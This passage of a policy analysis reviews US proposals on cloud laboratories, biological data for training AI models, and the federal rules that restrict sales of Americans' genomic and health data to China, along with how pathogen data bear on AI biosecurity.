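Under recommendation 4.1D, NSF would first assess the country's existing cloud labs and plan the network. It would consult the Department of Energy, NIST and a National Biotechnology Coordination Office, which a separate bill would create. NSF would then award competitive grants for at least two new labs, followed by at least three more, and connect them with existing ones. The Cloud LAB Act (S. 2676 in the Senate and H.R. 7801 in the House) is the legislative version of this proposal.

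Agencies have already started similar work without new legislation. The AI Action Plan also called for investment in automated, cloud-enabled laboratories, and in August 2025 NSF announced up to $100 million for a network of programmable cloud laboratories. The Department of Energy has turned to Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company that sells laboratory automation, for automated microbiology at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. Ginkgo has also endorsed the Living Library Act. A law would therefore mainly make the network harder for a later NSF director to drop, and Congress would still have to fund it every year.

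### Whether more data make better models

The Commission assumes that new data of both kinds will improve AI models. AlphaFold provides one of the clearest tests of this assumption for raw sequences. To predict a protein's shape, AlphaFold 2 compares it with related proteins from other species, many of them known only from DNA in soil or seawater. In their 2021 paper, Jumper and colleagues removed two large databases rich in these environmental sequences, and average accuracy fell by about six points on a 100-point scale. Removing either database alone lowered it by less than one point, because the other filled most of the gap. Accuracy hardly changed for most proteins but fell sharply for a few.

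The result supports collecting environmental sequences, but it also suggests that an additional sequence may be much more useful for a protein with almost no known relatives than for one with hundreds.

Basecamp Research, a British company, has invested heavily in collecting new sequences. It takes samples from around the world and says it has found more than a million species missing from public databases. In January 2026 it presented EDEN, a family of models trained on this collection, and reported that nearly all of the model-designed antimicrobial peptides it tested worked. Basecamp has a commercial interest in showing that its private data are valuable. The high success rate also doesn't show how much was due to the data rather than the model's size and design. Testing that would require training the same model on the same amount of public data and giving it the same task.

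Predicting function is harder. ProteinGym, a widely used benchmark, compares models' predictions with laboratory measurements of how mutations affect proteins. The largest of Meta's ESM-2 protein models, with 15 billion adjustable numbers, does slightly worse on it than a version less than a twentieth of its size. This comparison tests larger models rather than more data, but it shows that getting better at filling in hidden letters doesn't reliably make a model better at predicting what a mutation will do.

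Profluent, a protein design company, trained its ProGen3 models (2025) on 3.4 billion protein sequences. The larger models produced working proteins from a wider range of families than the smaller ones. They also gained more from further training on laboratory data, which improved both their predictions and their designs. So a large stock of sequences can make each later experiment more useful, which is a good argument for funding both sequencing and laboratory experiments.

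Automated labs can now produce measurements at large scale. In February 2026, OpenAI and Ginkgo reported that GPT-5 had designed experiments for Ginkgo's automated laboratory, which tested more than 36,000 mixtures for making a protein outside living cells. The best mixture cut production costs by 40% from the previous best result. Both companies had a commercial interest in the result, and the project optimized one process for one protein. The project is good evidence that a cloud lab can run a large search quickly, but weaker evidence that the data would improve a general model of biology.

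These results suggest that the Living Library should favor microbes from unusual places over large animals, at least if the aim is to train AI. A bacterial genome has a few million letters and consists mostly of genes, and a single soil sample can contain thousands of species. A salamander costs far more to sequence, and most of its genes closely resemble those of other amphibians. Including it may still be worthwhile for conservation or basic research, but the bill's criteria for choosing parks don't separate these goals.

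They also favor linking the two programs. Scientists could pick the most unusual genes from Yellowstone's hot springs, have a cloud lab make the proteins and test which ones withstand heat, then train models on the sequences and results. The Commission, however, would put sequencing at the Interior Department and cloud labs at NSF. The Living Library Act authorizes money for sequencing and storage but none specifically for testing what the genes do.

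## Keeping sensitive and genomic data from adversaries

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Block China from Obtaining Sensitive U.S. Biological Data* describes Recommendation 4.2A, on keeping bulk and sensitive data from China, as mainly a matter of oversight. The recommendation proposes no new ban. Two sets of rules from 2024 already restrict transfers, one enforced by the Justice Department and the other by the Federal Trade Commission. Congress would hold hearings with officials from both agencies, ask specifically about biological data, and add powers where the rules fall short. One reason for the Commission to want Congress involved is that the Justice Department's rule rests on an executive order, which a later president could revoke.

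### The harms and the evidence for them

The Commission warns that the Chinese government could link people to their genetic information and use it to learn their ancestry or track their health risks. There is strong evidence that China collects its own people's DNA for policing. In *Statement for the Record for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, Moreau (2026), a University of Leuven professor who has studied Chinese DNA profiling, puts the national police database at more than 150 million profiles. Evidence that China does the same to Americans is weak, and Moreau has seen no substantial evidence that the authorities collect foreigners' profiles for policing or mass surveillance.

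The Justice Department also lists blackmail, espionage and the intimidation of dissidents among the harms. But the recent cases in the introduction to its rule mostly involve location data from phones and fitness apps. These cases show that data on the open market can expose soldiers and officials, though location data does this much more directly than genomic data.

The public evidence is thinnest for military use. The Commission warns that the Chinese military could use biological data to fight wars and enhance human performance, and cites a letter from two members of Congress about BGI, a large Chinese sequencing company. Moreau searched 6,935 research articles involving BGI and found 25 with military co-authors. Most of these described ordinary hospital medicine, and only two, on adaptation to high altitude, were of concern. Secret work wouldn't appear in journals, so this doesn't rule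 out military use. But even the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026), a Washington think tank that wants tighter controls, doesn't describe a military project that used American genomes.

The concern about commercial advantage has the best support. One American cancer dataset covers 46% of the US population and has led to at least 17,000 papers, according to the Miami Herald's *China races to build record biobank to rival US drugs research*, a Bloomberg story from April 2026. Chinese scientists used the dataset heavily but with permission, so the complaint is mostly about unequal access.

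BGI's prenatal test is the clearest example of a privacy risk. In 2017, a visitor to its gene bank in Shenzhen photographed a display showing 1.99 million samples in the test's global database. Moreau infers that researchers in mainland China could see foreign customers' profiles at the time. Moreau doesn't show that anyone misused the profiles, but considers the risk of using BGI's sequencing services unacceptable.

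### Why removing names does not make a genome anonymous

A genome is essentially unique to one person and stays the same for life, so anyone with a second sample from that person can match the two. Sometimes people can be identified without a second sample. In a 2013 study that Moreau cites, Gymrek and colleagues read markers on the Y chromosomes of anonymous men in a public research database, then looked for the same markers on genealogy websites, where hobbyists post them with their surnames. This can reveal a man's surname because surnames and Y chromosomes both usually pass from father to son. The researchers narrowed the search using each man's age and state, and identified nearly 50 people, including relatives of the original participants.

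A person's genetic data can also expose relatives, because they share DNA. A child has half of each parent's DNA, and first cousins share about an eighth. In 2018, California police identified the Golden State Killer through distant relatives whose DNA was in a genealogy database. In 2023, hackers got into about 14,000 accounts at the consumer genetic testing company 23andMe, then used features that connect relatives to collect information on about 6.9 million people.

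The Commission cites the mix of microbes in the gut as an example of data that scientists once considered harmless but that became sensitive. People carry different strains, and many persist for months. With enough samples, a researcher can find a combination of microbial genes that occurs in only one person and search for it in later samples. In a 2015 study, Franzosa and colleagues could still pick out more than 80% of people this way up to a year later. The method requires an earlier sample from the same person, so gut data are harder to exploit than a genome. Still, the finding supports the Commission's proposal that Congress keep reviewing which data are sensitive.

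### What the Justice Department's rule covers

The Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025) carries out Executive Order 14117, which President Biden signed in February 2024. The rule took effect on April 8, 2025, the day the Commission published its report. It set up what the department calls the Data Security Program, which restricts deals with six countries of concern (China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela) and with "covered persons". These include companies based in those countries, foreign companies at least half owned by them, and people who live mainly there, but a Chinese graduate student in Boston counts as a US person.

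The rule applies mainly to bulk data. The regulation's text, the Department of Justice's *Access To U.S. Sensitive Personal Data And Government-Related Data* (2025), sets these thresholds:

| Type of data | Bulk means data on |
|---|---|
| Human genomes, including parts of them and genetic test results | More than 100 US persons |
| Other human 'omic data (proteins, RNA and chemical marks that affect gene activity) | More than 1,000 US persons |
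| Personal health data | More than 10,000 US persons |

The count covers 12 months of dealings between the same two parties. Removing names or encrypting the files makes no difference.

US companies may not sell or license any of these data in bulk to a covered person. They may still give a Chinese contractor, employee or investor access to bulk health data if they follow federal security requirements. They may not give such access to bulk 'omic data, or to blood or tissue that could yield them in bulk, whatever security measures they take. The ban on sales can also apply to AI models. In one example, the department treats licensing a chatbot that can reproduce the health data in its training set as a prohibited sale of those data. The same reasoning would apply to a model that had memorized patients' genomes.

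The rule's broad exemptions cover research under a federal grant, trials regulated by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and de-identified data that a foreign regulator needs to approve a drug. The rule also excludes data that anyone can get from an open repository. An American scientist may send bulk genomes to a Chinese co-author for a joint paper if neither pays the other, but may not sell the same data.

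The rule also has a gap for the Commission's own example, microbiome data. Its definition of 'omic data covers human molecules but not the DNA of gut microbes, so microbiome data fall outside the rule unless they count as health data.

### The 2024 Act and a sale of 100 genomes

The Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act, which Congress passed in April 2024, has no bulk threshold, so a data broker may not provide sensitive data on even one US resident to a foreign adversary or a company it controls. A 20% stake counts as control, compared with 50% under the Justice Department's rule. But the Act applies only to brokers, businesses paid to pass on data they did not collect directly from the people it describes. It also covers only data that could reasonably be linked to an individual.

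Suppose a drug company in Shanghai wants to buy American genomes:

| Sale | Justice Department rule | 2024 Act |
|---|---|---|
| A broker sells 100 genomes it bought from clinics | Allowed | Banned, if reasonably linkable to individuals |
| The broker sells 101 | Banned | Banned, on the same condition |
| A testing company sells 100 of its own customers' genomes | Allowed | Does not apply |
| The testing company sells 101 | Banned | Does not apply |

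Splitting the sale into batches of 60 and 41 within a year would still exceed the threshold, because the department would add them together. The rule covers genomes in any quantity if the seller markets them as belonging to soldiers or other federal employees. Studies like Gymrek's weaken the argument a broker might make that genomes without names are not linkable.

The clearest gap is that a testing company can sell up to 100 customers' genomes. That is too few to be of much use for training an AI model, but it could matter to a buyer who wanted information about particular people.

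The law firm Morrison Foerster's *FTC Looks to Leverage PADFAA Enforcement* reported in mid-2025 that the FTC had not publicly brought a case under the Act. Just Security's opinion piece *Before Enforcing the New Foreign Data Law (PADFAA)* urges Congress to fix the Act before anyone enforces it, partly because a broker can violate it without knowing who controls the buyer.

Violating the Justice Department's rule can bring a civil penalty of $377,700 or twice the value of the deal, as well as criminal charges. *DOJ's Bulk Sensitive Personal Data Rule* (2026), a July review by the law firm Morgan Lewis, mentions no penalty that the department has imposed. It describes a private lawsuit over online advertising data that relies on an alleged breach of the rule. A federal court allowed that suit to proceed in June. The public record doesn't show whether companies are complying or the agencies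 have barely investigated, so the Commission's proposed hearings could be useful.

### Other routes to the data

Until 2025, Chinese universities could apply to use NIH's controlled data, which are available only to approved researchers. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) barred institutions in the six countries of concern from using these data starting April 4, 2025. NIH also ended their ongoing projects, according to Fierce Biotech's *NIH blocks researchers in China, Russia and other countries from multiple databases*. This closed a route that the Justice Department had left open by exempting federally funded research. But Bloomberg reported that some Chinese scientists now work with partners in countries that still have access.

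Open NIH databases remain available to everyone. In December 2025, NIH proposed a policy specifying which human data must be under controlled access (NIH, 2025). The list includes genomes, health information, facial images and individual trial records, according to COSSA's *NIH Requests Public Input on New Human Data Protection Policies*. In November 2026, Harvard Medical School still listed the proposal as pending.

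Adversaries can also obtain genomic data by sequencing physical samples. Since October 24, 2025, NIH has barred recipients of its funding from sending any number of Americans' samples to countries of concern (NIH, 2025). The policy allows narrow exceptions, such as when only a laboratory in one of those countries has the necessary expertise and the donor consents. It does not cover samples collected without NIH support, though the Justice Department's rule may.

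American laboratories can also expose data by hiring a Chinese sequencing company. The BIOSECURE Act, section 851 of the NDAA for fiscal year 2026, bars federal agencies from buying from "biotechnology companies of concern" and from hiring contractors that use those companies' equipment or services to do the work, according to Mayer Brown's *Biotechnology and National Security* (2026). Because the Act is a purchasing rule, it doesn't cover data the companies already hold or private clinics that receive no federal money.

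A buyer could also obtain a database by acquiring the company that owns it. Another section of the same defense law, the U.S. Code's *Enhanced intelligence community support to secure United States biological data* (2025), requires the Director of National Intelligence to help agencies, including the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, review such purchases by foreign entities of concern. The director also had to brief Congress by mid-March 2026 on a formal process for this support. The section gives reviewers better information, but it doesn't give them any new power to block a sale.

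The bankruptcy of 23andMe in March 2025 showed that these rules on foreign adversaries do little for a customer who objects to an American buyer. The company held genetic data on about 15 million customers. The Justice Department's rule would have barred a sale of the database to a Chinese company, but the 2024 Act probably wouldn't have applied, since 23andMe collected the data from its own customers. A nonprofit led by co-founder Anne Wojcicki bought the business for $305 million.

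None of these limits would prevent theft. In April 2026, UK Biobank data appeared for sale on the Chinese platform Alibaba, even though the biobank vets its users and has them work on a controlled platform. Alibaba and the Chinese authorities helped remove the listing. NIH has tightened security standards for its own controlled repositories, but those standards don't apply to private companies.

Two bills from September 2026 would address breaches more widely. *House and Senate members propose legislation for CISA* (Starks, 2026) reports that the Protecting Biological Data Act would treat systems that handle genomic sequences as critical infrastructure. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would hire specialist staff and run joint exercises with industry. A companion bill covers biotechnology and biomanufacturing more generally. The bills could make theft harder, but they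 wouldn't restrict legal sales or public databases.

Congress could also more directly ban the disclosure of certain genetic information to China, as the proposed American Genetic Privacy Act would do. In a 2025 summary for Congress, the Congressional Research Service cited the bill as a possible response to recommendation 4.2.

### The cost to research and trials

Critics say the limits will deprive both countries of useful research. In Yicai Global's *US Access Ban to Biomedical Data to Hinder Innovative Int'l Cooperation Projects*, a life sciences practitioner said that many Chinese medical projects would struggle to access core databases. Chinese scientists told Bloomberg that the restrictions had already interrupted some work.

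The exemption for drug trials covers the data that the FDA needs, but it may not cover an exploratory study of the same patients outside the trial's protocol. Morgan Lewis also describes a conflict between Chinese and American rules on joint genetic research. Chinese rules entitle Chinese partners to all the records and require a backup in China, while an American partner may have to restrict the Chinese partners' access. The exemptions therefore answer the objections well for ordinary trials, but less well for joint genetic research. Neither side quantifies how much the rules have delayed trials.

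Compliance also takes money and time. Companies that use the restricted route must pay for independent audits each year and keep records for ten years. Moreau argues that the burden differs for universities, where time spent on paperwork means fewer papers and grants. Some scientists may switch to animal research or other fields.

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies replies that a single NIH policy for all genomic data would cost less than today's varied agreements. A single policy could help large institutions, but it might add work for small studies that now face few controls. A federation of scientific societies has asked NIH to clarify what institutions would have to do (Randolph, 2026, *FASEB Responds to Proposed NIH Controlled-Access Data Policy*).

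### How much China depends on American data

How much the limits affect China depends on how much it needs American data. In June, NSCEB cited an estimate of up to 80% from the Bloomberg story, which attributes it to one unnamed scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The scientist put the dependence at "around 80%" of bioscience, but the story gives no definition of dependence and no method for the estimate.

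A laboratory that checks a gene in an American database once a year depends on the database much less than one that trains models on its data. Chinese scientists have complained about relying on foreign databases before, but the example China Daily gave in 2021 was PubMed, a search engine for scientific papers. The 80% figure is best treated as an insider's impression that dependence is high.

The same scientist thought China would need five to ten years before it could rely on its own databases. The restrictions have probably added urgency, but China opened its national biobank in 2016, nine years before the NIH ban. The biobank now holds 10 million samples. Zhang Li, who is building a database on children's brain health in Beijing, told Bloomberg that the work matters regardless of geopolitics.

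A delay of five to ten years would outlast the three-year window in the Commission's warning, so the limits could be worthwhile even if China eventually catches up. But once China has its own databases, the United States will have lost much of its leverage, including any chance to trade access to American data for access to Chinese data.

### Pathogen data and AI models

Pathogen data, such as how a virus spreads or evades immunity, could help someone cause an outbreak, whereas a leaked human genome mainly threatens the person it came from and their relatives. An AI model trained on pathogen data might predict which changes would make a virus more dangerous. The model's user could be in any country, including the United States, so rules aimed at China are poorly suited to this risk. The Justice Department's rule even excludes pathogen-specific data that are mixed in with human 'omic data.

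In 2026, biosecurity researchers proposed setting access to biological data according to how hazardous it is. Nearly all of it would stay open. Controls would apply to the small part most likely to give an AI model dangerous abilities, ranging from identity checks to, for the most hazardous data, allowing only approved projects on secure computers. The proposals focus on new data because many sequences are already public.

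One argument for this approach comes from Evo 2, a DNA model from the Arc Institute, a California research organization. Its developers left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data, and the model performed poorly on them. Other researchers later gave it some of the missing ability by training it further on viral data. Leaving data out of an open model therefore gives limited protection if users can easily get the data elsewhere. The main objection is that controls could slow vaccine research, which often needs the same data. Officials would also have to revise the grades as models improved.

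The Commission's plan covers little of this. The Web of Biological Data could apply its tiers of access to pathogen data, although the Commission's list of distinctions omits such data. Recommendation 4.2A concerns only China. Elsewhere in its report, the Commission recommends reviewing and developing tools for biosafety and biosecurity.

The government has moved faster on a later step, when someone orders the DNA to build a design. By July 13, 2027, laboratories with federal funding must buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that follow a national screening policy. Screening could catch some dangerous orders regardless of the data or model the customer used, but it doesn't restrict the data used to train models.
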